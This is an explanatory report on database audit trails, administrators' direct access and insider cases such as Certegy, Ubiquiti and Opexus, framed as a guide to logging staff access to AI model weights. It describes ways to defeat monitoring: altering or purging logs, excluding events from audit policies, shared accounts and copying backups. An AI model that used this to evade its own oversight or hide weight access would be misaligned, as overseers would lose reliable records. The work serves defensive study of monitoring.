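# Database administrators, application audit trails, and what their record predicts for logging access to AI model weights

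## What does an application audit trail record, and who works beneath it?

Most large organisations keep their records in databases, but most of their staff never use a database directly. A bank clerk or payroll assistant works in an application, a program that fetches records from the database, displays them and saves changes. Many applications also keep a log of what each user does, called the application-level audit trail. An auditor would naturally start there when a figure looks wrong or a customer complains that someone has read her file. The administrators who run the database, its servers and its backups can reach the same records without opening the application, and the application does not log that access.

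The glossary entry *audit trail* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two definitions. The first is a record of who has accessed a system and what operations they performed over a given period. The second is stricter and requires a chronological record from which a reader can reconstruct the events around an operation, from its start to its result. *Audit Trails*, a chapter of NIST's introductory security handbook, explains that a computer system may keep several trails, each for one type of activity. An entry should generally give the time of the event, the user's ID, the program or command that triggered it and the result.

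Applications can go well beyond that minimum, enough for an employer to watch a clerk closely. NIST suggests that a database application record the individual rows or columns that someone read or changed, and for sensitive data a "before" and "after" picture of each modified record. SAP, the German company whose software runs accounting and payroll at many large firms, also offers a log of read access. According to *RAL*, a practitioner's guide to that feature, a reviewer can look up the actual value that a user had on screen. In an example from NIST, a manager might notice from entries like these that one person in a personnel office prints far more records than the average user, perhaps because he is selling them.

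The people who work beneath the application are privileged users, meaning people or accounts that can configure, operate or override a system. *Ten Database Activities Enterprises Need to Monitor* (Wheatman, 2010), a note for the research firm Gartner, lists database administrators, system administrators and "superusers" among them. Direct access is any use of the data that bypasses the application.

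### The layers, from the screen to the backup

The application is the top layer. Its administrators create user accounts and decide which screens each user may open. Its log is the best record of what an action meant, because a request at this layer still has a business description ("opened customer record", "approved payment") and is tied to a named person. *Auditing Issues In Secure Database Management Systems* (Graubart, Wisseman and colleagues, 1996), a report for the US National Computer Security Center, notes that many studies favoured auditing at this level for that reason.

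The application commonly logs in to the database through one shared service account for all its users. The application's own team and the database administrators usually manage this account between them. The account has no log of its own, but it affects the log of the layer below. Oracle's *Managing Security for Application Developers*, a guide from one of the main database makers, calls this the "One Big Application User" model and says that many commercial packages work this way. If one account performs every action in the database, auditing there cannot show which person was responsible, so the application has to do its own auditing. Oracle's *About the End-User Security Context* describes a newer feature that sends the real user's identity with every request, so that the database can distinguish users even over a shared connection. The same documentation keeps a direct logon option for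 analysts and developers, so the feature improves the record of people who go through the application but does not stop others from bypassing it.

Database administrators (DBAs) run the next layer, the database software. They create tables and accounts, tune slow queries and repair damage. The software can keep a log, called the native database audit, of logins and of the statements it receives from any program, including the clerk's application and the DBA's query tool. However, DBAs often run this log too.

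The database runs on a server's operating system, which system administrators look after. Its tables are stored as files on the server's disks. The operating system's log can show who logged in to the server, which programs they started and which files they opened, but nothing more detailed. Graubart and colleagues point out that the typical object in an operating system is a file, while a database has tables, rows, indexes and more. NIST warns that system-level trails may not be able to track events within applications. The database software also opens its files under its own account, so a file-level log looks much the same whether a clerk, a DBA or an overnight batch job asked for the data.

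The lowest layer is storage, which includes the disk systems and the copies an organisation keeps in case of failure. Storage and backup administrators or a cloud provider's staff run it. Its logs can record administrators' logins and the creation, copying and restoring of backups, but they hold nothing about customers or payments. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a NIST draft (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), has separate sections on backups, on replication and mirroring (copies kept continuously in step with the original), on snapshots (the state of a disk at one moment), on auditing and on administrative access. Each kind of copy may hold the whole database, and someone who reads the copied files does not need the database software that would have logged a query. In a small organisation, one person may well run the bottom three layers.

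### One customer record and three people

Suppose a bank's customer rings about a charge, and a clerk opens the customer's record in the application. Later that day, a DBA queries the same row directly with a database tool. That night, a system administrator copies a backup of the whole database to another machine. The table shows what each log could record about these three acts if the organisation had switched it on and nobody had tampered with it.

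| Log | Clerk opens the record | DBA queries the row directly | System administrator copies a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-level audit trail | Yes: clerk's name, record, time | No entry | No entry |
| Native database audit | Yes, but often only under the shared service account | Yes, under the account the DBA used | No entry |
| Operating system log | Nothing about the record | Perhaps a login to the server; nothing about the row | Login, and the file copy if file auditing is on |
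| Storage or backup log | No entry | No entry | Yes, if the copy went through the backup system |

All three people could reach the customer's data, and the system administrator could also reach every other customer's, unless the bank encrypts its backups and keeps the key from him. The application-level audit trail has an entry for only one of the three. Oracle makes the same point with a human resources application. Someone with a query tool and database access can query the data without going through the application, bypassing all of its built-in security measures.

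No row of the table covers all three acts usefully, so an investigator who wanted a full account of them would have to match several logs by time and account. Graubart and colleagues wrote in 1996 that an organisation may audit the same thread of activity at three levels (the operating environment, the operating system and the database), with different detail at each, and that investigators may need to compare and reconcile the trails after a suspected breach. Even the reconciled record ends with the copying of the backup, because none of the four logs covers what happens to the copy on another machine.

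### Missing entries and altered entries

A log can fail in integrity or in completeness. Log integrity means that nobody can change or remove entries unnoticed once the system has written them, and log completeness means that every relevant action produced an entry. Graubart and colleagues ask for both, saying that a trustworthy trail must accurately and completely reflect the events that occurred and that the system must protect it from modification.

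Their report also quotes an older example, from when computer centres used an accounting log to bill customers for machine time. A centre lost revenue if the log left out billable events, and customers could commit fraud if they were able to alter the entries. Locking the log away would have prevented the fraud but not the omissions.

Several familiar protections lock the record in this way to preserve its integrity. NIST recommends digital signatures, which reveal later changes to a file, and write-once devices, which prevent anyone from overwriting an entry. In the bank's case, the application-level audit trail might have perfect integrity, with the clerk's entry exactly as the application wrote it, and still contain no trace of the DBA or the system administrator.

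Whether that trail is complete depends on which actions count as relevant. It may be a complete record of what users did in the application but still be missing a lot as a record of who has seen the customer's data. An auditor who needs to know who has seen the data can easily accept the application's trail by mistake. The 1996 report calls for developers to show that an audit mechanism accurately and completely records the events "given to it". The application's mechanism can pass that test and still miss the DBA's query, because it never receives the query.

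A preventive control stops an act, for instance by refusing a permission or withholding a password, while a detective control produces evidence of the act so that somebody can respond. An audit trail is a detective control, but it also has some preventive effect because, as NIST argues, users are less likely to try to get round a policy if they know that a log will record their actions. NIST also warns that even the best-planned trail is of limited value without timely review.

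Wheatman, an analyst writing in 2010, judges that preventive controls on privileged users' access to data are difficult to implement, but that detective controls can limit the damage and preserve the audit trail. He gives no count of cases. He says the scale of the problem is hard to assess because many enterprises are reluctant to admit to such cases, and he relies on anecdotal evidence that it is significant. If he is even roughly right about prevention, enterprises depend heavily on their logs, and particularly on those logs being complete.

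### Why administrators have such broad access

Database administrators need some access to the data because some of their work consists of handling it. When a disk fails, they have to restore the files, and the restored database contains everything the old one did. When a table is damaged, they have to inspect and repair it. When a query suddenly slows down, they may need to run it against the real tables, because its speed depends on how much data the tables hold and how the values are spread. Routine operation also requires considerable rights. In SAP's documentation for one of its older systems on an Oracle database, the operator's account has authority to start up and shut down the database.

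Wheatman nonetheless holds that administrators can almost always do their jobs without seeing the contents of the tables. An undated thread on an SAP forum, *Auditors.......not SAP related*, gives some idea of what an exception looks like. The auditors of a company running SAP on MaxDB, another database product, had asked for logs of manipulation at the database level, but only for the accounts of people who log directly onto the database. A contributor replied that in SAP systems only the DBAs do this, and that the accounts they usually work with cannot read the application's data. Extensive query analysis, however, required a direct connection to the application's own tables, and MaxDB had no means of auditing what happened there.

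This is one reply about one product, but it fits Wheatman's claim better than it first appears to. An administrator may need the data on only a few days a year, but those days are hard to predict and often come during an outage, so organisations are tempted to leave the access in place all year.

### How the problem reached practitioners

In *Unix and Oracle access audit for SAP*, posted to the same forum on 29 December 2005, Patankar (2005) wrote that his company ran SAP's R/3 business software on an Oracle database, and that its auditors wanted a log of access to the database from the operating system, bypassing the SAP layer. His example was a person who logs in to the server, opens the database's own query tool and views or modifies a financial document. The auditors had not suggested how to record this, and he wrote that the system administrators and DBAs were "a little stumped" about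 the scope of the request.

A login to the server belongs in the operating system's log, and the query belongs in the database's. A "financial document" exists only in the application, and beneath it there are only rows in tables. The company in the MaxDB thread had the same problem. Its auditors wanted logs on the tables with business-critical data, but the employee asking for help pointed out that SAP has over 70,000 tables and that he did not know how to pick out the right ones. At Patankar's company, the system administrators and DBAs who were working out how to build the record were, awkwardly, among the people whose activity it would cover.

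AI companies now face a version of the auditors' request. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. Running a model to get an output is called inference, and requests for it normally pass through an inference gateway, where the company logs them. Some staff have weight access, meaning they can read, copy, load or alter the weights without going through the gateway. The question is what record remains when they use that access, and how far the long experience with database administrators can predict whether that record will be good enough.

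## Why can the database's own audit log not hold its administrators to account?

In the bank example, only the native database audit had an entry for the row that the DBA queried. But a bank that switches that log on and has somebody read it still can't fully rely on it to watch its DBAs, because they usually control at least part of the process that produces the entries.

### How an entry comes about

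An audit policy selects the events to record, such as failed logins, new accounts or reads of a salary table. In *Provisioning Audit Policies*, a chapter of its current security guide, Oracle advises customers to keep these policies selective and focused. Most events at any site therefore leave no entry. Graubart and colleagues write that the DBA, a database security officer or the table's owner typically decides what to record.

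The database software, or engine, then writes an entry each time a statement matches the policy. A DBA cannot easily change the vendor's code that does this, but he does start, stop and configure the engine. According to Oracle's 2001 manual for release 9i, the engine creates the entry while the statement runs and keeps it even if the user cancels the change. Oracle's 2002 administrator's guide notes that the standard entry did not include the data, so an entry for a changed salary gave neither the old figure nor the new one.

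Finally, the entry goes to a table inside the database, a file on the server or a collector on another machine. DBAs control the table, and system administrators control the file. Ideally, a security team runs the collector.

Any of these stores can fill up. In Oracle 9i, when the audit table was full, the database refused any statement it was supposed to audit, and ordinary users might be unable to connect. When the operating system's trail was full, some actions that Oracle always audited went ahead without a record. US government rules of the time required secure products to offer the option of stopping when the log was full. Few banks would want payments to stop for that reason, so somebody has to clear old entries regularly, and that person needs the power to delete them.

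### What was already clear in 1996

Graubart and colleagues had discussed most of these weaknesses by 1996. The government criteria they describe required all but the least trusted products to be able to audit the actions of privileged users. Informix and Oracle were the two database makers whose products had completed the government's evaluation. Informix's product had a separate list of events to audit for all database security administrators. Nobody could delete the list, but the administrators it applied to also managed it.

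Their report also describes an intrusion in which the attackers altered the audit trail to hide what they had done. They did it so clumsily that the trail shrank, which is how the victims first noticed the attack.

Graubart and colleagues thought it dangerous to rely on ordinary permissions to protect the audit trail, because any user or program that can act as the trail's owner can also change it. A DBA can often do this. They suggested sending entries elsewhere, such as to a write-once device or a duplicate store, and noted that an audit server could also compare entries from several systems.

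### Oracle's administrators from 2001 to 2014

Oracle's main product took longer to audit its administrators. In *Auditing actions done by the DBA*, posted to a database newsgroup on 28 May 2001, Amador (2001) quoted a statement in Oracle's documentation that sessions with administrator privileges never generated audit records. He asked whether a DBA could therefore change tables without leaving a trace, and whether another company sold a remedy.

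The statement appears in Oracle's 2001 manual and in the manual for the preceding release, 8i. Oracle explained that these connections bypass certain internal features so that administrators can start, stop and recover the database. This is partly reasonable, because a database that is not yet running cannot write to its own tables, but it does not explain why an administrator's queries should go unrecorded once the database is running.

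The answer to Amador's question was nearly yes. Oracle always wrote an entry to the operating system's audit trail when someone started the database, shut it down or connected with administrator privileges. The startup entry recorded whether auditing was on, to deter administrators from restarting the database with auditing off. These entries showed a reviewer when a DBA had connected and from which terminal, but not what the DBA did next.

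Oracle added administrator auditing in 2002, in the second release of 9i. A new setting recorded every successful statement from administrator connections, but it was off by default (Oracle, 2002). The entries went to an operating system file rather than a database table. In its security guide for the next version, 10g, Oracle explains that this lets an auditor with full rights on the server hold to account all the DBAs who lack those rights. Older versions did not have the setting. In March 2006 a forum user asked in *audit_sys* (oracram, 2006) why an 8i database did not recognise it, and a reply quoted the list of features that were new in the 2002 release.

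In 2014, Oracle databases still did not record administrators' statements unless somebody had changed a setting. *Auditing Oracle Database* (Rahman, 2014), an article in the journal of ISACA, a professional association of IT auditors, therefore told auditors to check that setting.

### A DBA and his auditors in 2003

A year after the new setting appeared, Kazimierczyk (2003), in *audit response*, asked the same newsgroup for help with an internal audit at his company. The auditors had found that DBAs could edit or disable application audit trails and make unauthorised changes to application data, and that nobody monitored the DBAs adequately. Management had agreed to monitor them more closely and had given Kazimierczyk, himself a DBA, the job of planning the monitoring.

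He did not dispute the findings. His company already did more than many. Its DBAs used personal accounts for most of their work, and it produced regular reports on privileged accounts and on attempts to change the audit options. But he conceded that a determined DBA could do harm undetected, and so could the Unix administrators and even some application administrators. He could suggest little except more reports, and he expected that nobody would have time to read them.

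Peasland (2003), a contractor at a government facility that the US National Security Agency had audited, replied in *Re: audit response* that every system has some account with complete control over it. He argued that management therefore has to trust somebody, because whoever holds that account's password can get round any security measure. His own workplace relied on extensive background checks. Later in the same thread, quarkman (2003), in *Re: audit response*, disagreed, arguing that security need not depend on trust and should not where it is really needed.

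Peasland seems right about any single system. His argument is weaker when the log is on a second machine that other people run, because the DBA's password gives no control over that machine.

### What unified auditing changed

Oracle introduced its current mechanism, unified auditing, in release 12c. According to Oracle's *Introduction to Auditing*, it is on by default from release 12.2, and Oracle dropped support for the older mechanism in release 23ai.

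The new mechanism protects the log much better. Oracle's FAQ describes an audit table that accepts only new entries and belongs to an account that nobody can log in to. Any direct attempt to change or delete an entry fails and is itself recorded. Oracle's *Considerations for Transitioning from Traditional to Unified Auditing* shows that the database also now always records changes to the audit policies, which it did not do before.

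Log completeness has improved less. The database always records administrators' statements until it opens for use, but after that, according to Oracle's *Unified Auditing*, the organization running the database has to set up the auditing. Oracle supplies a policy that covers everything privileged users do, but it is off by default. The policy that is on by default in new databases covers acts such as creating accounts and granting privileges. At a bank that kept these defaults, the log would record a DBA creating an account, but if he read a customer's row, it would record at most his login. For such reads, the default is not much better than it was when Amador asked his question.

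Somebody also has to empty the new trail from time to time. According to Oracle's *Monitoring Database Activity with Auditing*, holders of an audit administrator role can do this, and Oracle recommends assigning the role to security staff rather than DBAs. In the latest version of Oracle's Database Vault product, even the most powerful accounts cannot open the trail without a separate authorisation, according to *Creating Unified Audit Policies and Accessing Audit Records*. These protections depend on how well the organisation divides the duties.

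Pete Finnigan, a consultant who specialises in Oracle security, examined the audit table in 2025. He reports in *The Security of AUDSYS and AUDSYS.AUD$UNIFIED* that nobody can now delete chosen entries, as was possible with the old table, but that an authorised user can still delete everything before a given date. In one configuration he tested, the log did not record the purge, although he had expected it to.

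Other database products have similar weaknesses. Nissan (2025) writes in *MemTraceDB* that audit logs are entirely under the control of a database administrator. Two of his examples, a common audit log for PostgreSQL and the general query log of MySQL, are readable text files, so anyone with sufficient rights over files on the server can alter them. He adds that in SQL Server, Oracle, MySQL and PostgreSQL, administrators also manage the transaction log, a second record of recent changes kept for recovery after a crash. Nissan is presenting a tool for cases where the logs have failed, so he has a reason to stress their weaknesses. "Entirely" is too strong for a current Oracle system whose audit roles belong to someone else, but it is about right for a site where one team does everything.

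### What sending entries off the machine repairs

The usual remedy, the one from 1996, is to send each entry to a collector on another machine as soon as the engine writes it. If the DBAs have no rights on the collector, its copy is an independent record. Finnigan's undated post *Auditing DBA's?* advised companies to write administrators' entries to a place that the DBAs cannot reach, or to copy the audit table to another database in real time or at regular intervals. Real-time copying is better because a DBA can alter an entry that is waiting for a nightly transfer.

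Forwarding audit entries to another machine works best against someone who tampers with the stored trail. Once an entry has been forwarded, deleting the local copy achieves little, and the mismatch is evidence of tampering. From release 18c, Oracle can send parts of the unified audit trail to the operating system's logging service. Finnigan notes that an investigator can compare what remains of the trail with these copies, although they are shorter than the original entries.

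Forwarding gives much less protection against an administrator who can change the audit policy. If the policy does not select an event, the engine writes no entry and the collector receives nothing. Nissan criticises a commercial log analyser on these grounds, because it builds its reports from native logs and so misses whatever happens while a privileged user has suspended logging. Forwarding still helps indirectly. Current Oracle releases always record a change of policy, so the collector should receive an entry for the change, and a reviewer who sees it promptly can ask the DBA about it. A reviewer might also notice that a busy database is sending few or no entries, but would probably not notice a small exclusion that has been in the policy for years. Graubart and colleagues also wanted to restrict who can read the trail, because it reveals what the system is auditing, though DBAs will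 often know this anyway.

Audit trails can also miss reads. Many organisations build their trails from triggers, small programs that the database runs when somebody adds, changes or deletes a row. Triggers capture the values before and after a change well, but Nissan points out that no database product runs them on reads. If a DBA looks through customers' records and changes nothing, a trail built this way has no entry to forward.

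The database engine's own audit can record reads. Oracle 9i introduced fine-grained auditing, which writes an entry when a query returns rows that meet a chosen condition. Oracle's example is a tax authority that wants to know which tax returns its employees have looked at. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a read. In an example from Graubart and colleagues, a query on a table without an index makes the database fetch every row to find the few that match. Logging every fetched row would produce a huge and largely meaningless trail. The alternative is to record the text of the query, but the data may have changed by the time an investigator wants to know what the query returned.

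Forwarding also does not restore the names that a shared service account hides, because the collector receives the same entries as the local log. A similar loss occurs when one Oracle database queries another over a stored link. The second database audits the statements under the link's account, and the first cannot audit what happens in the second.

A DBA or developer who knows the service account's password can log in with it directly, and the account name alone does not distinguish them from the application. Oracle therefore advises customers to monitor all access from outside the trusted path, including access by application service accounts. A collector can help match users across systems if it also receives the operating system's logins and the application's own trail. Graubart and colleagues point out that this requires either the same user name on each system or a record that links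 one name to the other.

The last limit is performance. Oracle reports that auditing privileged users typically has an effect on performance too small to measure. The effect is about 1% at a couple of thousand entries a minute, 2% to 5% of processor time beyond 6,000, and still in single digits at 36,000. These are the vendor's own figures, partly from internal tests, and a busy production system may do worse. If they are roughly right, performance is a poor reason not to audit a handful of DBAs, though a better one not to record every query from an application with thousands of users. Finnigan, who sells a product for setting up audit trails, finds that companies still regard auditing as a large task and a threat to performance, and often do not bother.

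Forwarding moves storage and analysis to another machine, but the database still has to produce each entry. The organisation also has to decide what happens when the collector is unreachable, which is the same problem as a full audit table. Kazimierczyk's objection still applies, because somebody has to find time to read the entries, and a collector gathers more of them than any single database.

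## What have insiders with administrator access done, and how were they caught?

Court papers, official reports and press coverage describe administrators and engineers who abused their access. These accounts usually describe what the insiders took or destroyed and how they were caught, but seldom what the logs contained. In most of the cases below, the first warning came from a customer, a faulty service, a newspaper or another source outside the logs.

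### Customer records at Certegy

Certegy Check Services, a Florida subsidiary of Fidelity National Information Services, processed cheques for shops. William Sullivan, a senior DBA there, was responsible for enforcing data access rights, according to Finextra, so his job included preventing this kind of theft.

Sullivan admitted to a conspiracy that ran from the beginning of 2002 to June 2007, in which he stole about 8.4 million customer records, which included names, addresses, and bank and card details. According to the trade report *EMPLOYEE ADMITS STEALING FIDELITY DATA*, an accomplice paid more than $580,000 for them. American Banker's *Guilty Plea in Fidelity National/Certegy Data Theft* adds that the accomplice resold them to direct marketers, among others. Sullivan was sentenced to four years and nine months.

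He apparently carried the data out of the building physically to avoid detection, so software monitoring the company's outgoing network traffic would not have caught this.

The thefts came to light when a shop that Certegy served noticed that customers who paid by cheque were then receiving marketing calls and letters, the company said in July 2007. Certegy searched its own systems, found no breach and called in the US Secret Service, which traced the data to a business that Sullivan owned. The public learned of the case through a civil lawsuit, according to insideARM.

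Certegy also had trouble working out how much its DBA had taken. It first announced 2.3 million records, including 2.2 million bank accounts and 99,000 card accounts. It soon raised the figure to 8.5 million in filings with the US securities regulator, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. With a complete log of what the DBA had read, Certegy's first figure would probably have been closer, though it may have had the log entries and needed more time to go through them.

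### Classified documents at the NSA

Edward Snowden worked for contractors of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii and had been a system administrator. A 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General, which does not name him, puts the loss at about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

The public learned of it in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents Snowden had given to journalists. He then identified himself. That August, unnamed officials told the Associated Press that he had deleted or bypassed electronic logs, and that this was making it hard to establish what he had taken. If they were right, investigators had to estimate the 1.5 million figure from an incomplete record, and it should carry a wide margin of error.

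The NSA responded with 40 security measures, some aimed at privileged users, which the 2016 audit found only partly in place. Sullivan had been stealing for over five years when a customer of his employer noticed the effects. Snowden's thefts went on for about nine months, and they might have stayed hidden much longer if he had wanted the documents for himself or a foreign government.

### The Athens wiretaps

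In 2004 and early 2005, somebody tapped the mobile phones of about 100 people and offices in Greece. Schneier's *More on Greek Wiretapping* lists the prime minister and the US embassy among the targets. The calls went through Vodafone Greece's Ericsson-made exchanges, the large computers that connect calls.

Prevelakis and Spinellis, two computer scientists, reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007), partly from testimony to the Greek parliament. Exchanges of this kind can copy a call so that the police can listen to it under a warrant. Staff normally control this function through a separate management application, where they enter each authorised interception and which keeps the record of them. Vodafone's exchanges had the interception function, but the company had not installed the management application. The intruders planted software that switched the function on directly and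 sent copies of the calls to 14 prepaid phones.

This is the clearest example of direct access in the public record, although it did not involve a database. The application-level audit trail had no record of the interceptions because the application was not there. The intruders also had to return occasionally to update the list of monitored numbers, and they kept that activity out of the other logs, according to the article, as quoted by 404 Tech Support (2012).

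The software interfered with text messages, which led to its discovery. Vodafone referred the delivery problems to Ericsson, whose technicians found the rogue code. The Register (2007) reports that the code was 6,500 lines long and written in a specialist language that few programmers know.

Vodafone then damaged the evidence by removing the rogue software at once, when it could have watched to see who came back to use it. In July 2005 it also erased important log data and destroyed the visitors' sign-in books at one exchange. Greek regulators fined the company €76 million in December 2006, and the police had arrested nobody by July 2007.

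Prevelakis and Spinellis leave open whether the intruders broke in from outside or had help from an insider. The Register points out that a Greek firm had done much of Ericsson's software development for these exchanges, so people in Greece had the necessary skills. That adds possible suspects but is weak evidence against anyone at Vodafone. The case belongs here because the intruders had an administrator's power over the exchanges, however they got it.

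### Extortion at Ubiquiti

Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the American network equipment maker Ubiquiti, had credentials for its cloud servers and source code repository. In December 2020 he used those credentials to copy gigabytes of confidential data, and he altered logs to hide what he had done, according to the Justice Department's announcements of his plea and sentence.

By January 2021 Ubiquiti knew about the intrusion, and Sharp was on the team dealing with it. While there, he anonymously demanded 50 bitcoin from the company, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal how he had got in. Ubiquiti refused to pay. After the FBI searched his home in March, he posed as a whistleblower and told the press that the company had played down the breach. Its share price fell by about 20%, which cut its market value by over $4 billion. A judge sentenced him to six years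 in prison in May 2023.

Investigators identified Sharp because his home internet connection failed briefly during the copying, and his home's network address then appeared in the records of the session. Altering the logs had not removed every trace of him, but the investigators were lucky that the connection failed. Until they identified him, Sharp was helping the company investigate his own intrusion.

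### Deleted government databases at Opexus

Opexus, a contractor in Washington, sells software that US agencies use to manage investigations and handle Freedom of Information Act requests, and it hosts some of the data. In 2023 and 2024 it hired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter as engineers. Both had gone to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to crimes that included conspiring to hack into a government computer. Opexus later admitted that its background checks had missed this, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. The company found out when a customer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, ran its own check before letting Sohaib work with its data.

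Opexus fired both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. It cut off Sohaib's access but overlooked Muneeb's, according to TechSpot. During the meeting, Muneeb blocked other users from an Internal Revenue Service database, deleted a General Services Administration database, and went on to delete 33 more. Over an hour after he was fired, he copied 1,805 files to a USB drive. These details of Muneeb's actions come from Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a Bloomberg story that draws on a report by Mandiant, the security firm that investigated.

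The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* gives a higher total of about 96 databases, deleted over several hours. The damage was obvious without a log, because two of the company's main systems failed and government staff began asking why. Some data was permanently lost. Several agencies told people who had filed information requests over four days in February that their requests were lost, and at the Export-Import Bank the gap lasted a month.

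The logs appear to have been more useful once the investigation began. Mandiant could tie both the deletions and the copied files to Muneeb's user account. That contradicted Opexus, which had told customers it had no evidence that the former employees had taken sensitive information. But Sohaib claimed in an email to government customers that everyone logged in to the databases with the same username and password. If that was true, the native database audit could not have distinguished one engineer from another, and Mandiant must have relied partly on other records. Sohaib had an obvious grievance, and the FBI set out to check his claim.

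Prosecutors say the brothers also destroyed evidence. TechSpot reports that Muneeb asked an AI chatbot how to clear system logs, but does not say whether he cleared any. Investigators also obtained a transcript of the brothers' conversation during the deletions, which is unusually good evidence that no logging policy would have produced.

Earlier in the same case, on 1 February, while both brothers were still employed at Opexus, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Sohaib queried the commission's database, which evidently stored the password in readable form, and passed it on. Somebody then used it to get into the complainant's email. In the indictment, prosecutors also accuse Muneeb of transferring about 5,400 usernames and passwords to a computer he controlled. Nothing in the Justice Department's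 account suggests that Opexus noticed Sohaib's query at the time. The query apparently raised no alarm for over two weeks, whereas the brothers' deletion of data raised one within hours.

Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, but has since tried to withdraw the plea. A jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The court had planned to sentence him on 9 September. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a case page updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026, but it is unclear from the page which brother the hearing concerns.

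### An allegation at the National Labor Relations Board

In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, an IT worker at the US National Labor Relations Board, made a whistleblower disclosure to Congress about staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that President Trump had set up that January. According to National Public Radio, Berulis alleged that DOGE staff had sought accounts with the highest level of access and an exemption from logging. He also reported a spike of about ten gigabytes in data leaving the board's systems.

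An agency spokesman denied this at the time. He said DOGE had neither requested nor received access to the agency's systems, and that the agency had looked into Berulis's concerns and found no breach.

The table below omits this case because it rests on one employee's disputed account. The kind of request he described still matters because an account exempt from logging would leave no entries to alter, whereas Sharp had to alter logs after the fact. The best evidence would be a record of who requested the exemption and who approved it.

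### The five cases compared

| Case | Access held | Harm | What the application-level audit trail showed | Logs altered? | What revealed the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certegy, 2002–07 | Senior DBA who enforced access rights | About 8.4 million customer records sold | Not reported; the company's own search found no breach | Not reported | A shop linked cheque payments to marketing calls |
| Vodafone Greece, 2004–05 | Control of the exchanges; insider help suspected, not proved | About 100 phones tapped | Nothing; the application was not installed | Activity kept out of the logs; Vodafone later erased log data | Faults in text messages |
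| NSA, 2012–13 | Contractor who had worked as a system administrator | About 1.5 million documents, by official estimate | Not reported | Yes, according to unnamed officials | Publication in newspapers |
| Ubiquiti, 2020–21 | Developer with cloud and source-code credentials | Gigabytes of data copied; demand for $1.9 million | Not reported | Yes | The company found the intrusion; a home network address identified him |
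| Opexus, 2025 | Engineers with administrative access, one still active after dismissal | About 96 databases deleted; 1,805 files copied | Not reported | Evidence destroyed; not clear whether this included logs | Outages that customers noticed |

The column for the application-level audit trail has a clear answer only for the Athens case, where there was no application to keep a trail. Prosecutors need to prove who did something, but they have no reason to explain which logs missed it, and victims have good reasons to keep quiet about that too. These cases are therefore better evidence of how such acts come to light than of how well any particular log worked.

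### What the CERT studies found

Five well-known cases are a poor sample. The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, made the most careful early attempt at a larger one. Their researchers collected insider incidents from 1996 to 2002, studied the case files, and held interviews where they could.

*Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents in which insiders set out to harm an organisation or a person in it. Of these insiders, 86% had held technical jobs, and about 90% had received system administrator or other privileged access when hired. Fewer than half still had authorised access when they attacked, and 59% were former employees or contractors. The Akhters, who had been dismissed, fit this description closely.

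Organisations discovered most of these attacks only when a system behaved oddly or stopped working. Logs became important afterwards, when investigators tried to identify who was responsible. The Opexus case followed the same sequence twenty years later.

The companion study, *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), covered 23 incidents involving 26 insiders, most of them after money. Only 23% of the insiders held technical jobs, and only 17%, about four people, had administrator access. Most of the others were ordinary users who abused the access they needed for work. An application-level audit trail has a good chance of recording a clerk who commits fraud through the application, so a bank that judged its trail by its fraud cases might overrate it.

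In the banking study, people with no responsibility for security again detected most of the incidents (61%), and customers alone detected 35%. Once somebody had noticed, system logs helped to identify the insider in 74% of the incidents.

These percentages come from small samples, and a handful of different cases would shift them considerably. The incidents are also more than twenty years old and date from when few organisations had the monitoring tools available today. It would be unwise to use 90% or 17% as an estimate for any present-day company. The contrast between the two studies is large enough to take more seriously. Saboteurs tended to have technical privileges, while people who committed fraud at banks mostly did not need them.

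The 90% figure is the share of known saboteurs who had held privileged access. It doesn't show how many privileged users become saboteurs. Working that out would require counting the administrators who did nothing wrong, and nobody has that number for the organisations in the sample.

### Only discovered cases can be counted

These studies and the table include only cases that somebody discovered. Usually the victim also had to report the case, since the researchers worked from criminal investigations and public reports. Enterprises are reluctant to admit to such cases, as Wheatman remarked, and if a company quietly dismisses a DBA for reading customers' files, the case isn't counted.

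This matters more because some kinds of abuse are more likely to come to light than others. A deleted database stops working, and an extortionist has to contact the victim. When someone copies data, the original stays in place, so the people who depend on it notice nothing unless the thief sells or publishes the copy, and they have even less to notice when someone only reads the data.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose administrators commit 100 acts of sabotage and 100 acts of secret copying in a year, and their employers discover 90 of the sabotage cases and 10 of the copying cases. A researcher who collects every discovered case will find that 90% are sabotage, although the true share is half. She will also find that every act in her files was detected, although half of all the acts were not, and she could not identify either error from the files alone.

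The real proportions are unknown, so nobody can simply correct for this bias, but its direction is fairly clear. Known cases probably overstate the share of sabotage relative to copying and reading, and they make abuse look easier to discover than it is. The length of Sullivan's thefts also suggests that abuse is hard to discover. If a shop had not compared its customers' complaints with their cheques, or if his buyers had used the data more discreetly, the Certegy case would not be known.

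The effect also makes logs look more useful for identifying culprits than they are. The 74% in the banking study is a share of the cases that investigators were able to examine. When logs are missing or useless, an organisation is less likely to notice the incident, and investigators are less likely to find the person responsible. The Athens interception is an exception because it was noticed when it caused a malfunction, but investigators still did not identify the culprit.

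On the other hand, these cases may understate how much abuse logging prevents. If an administrator decides not to read a colleague's salary because a log would record it, there is no case to count. Collecting more cases would not show how often this happens.

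## Does dividing duties among administrators work?

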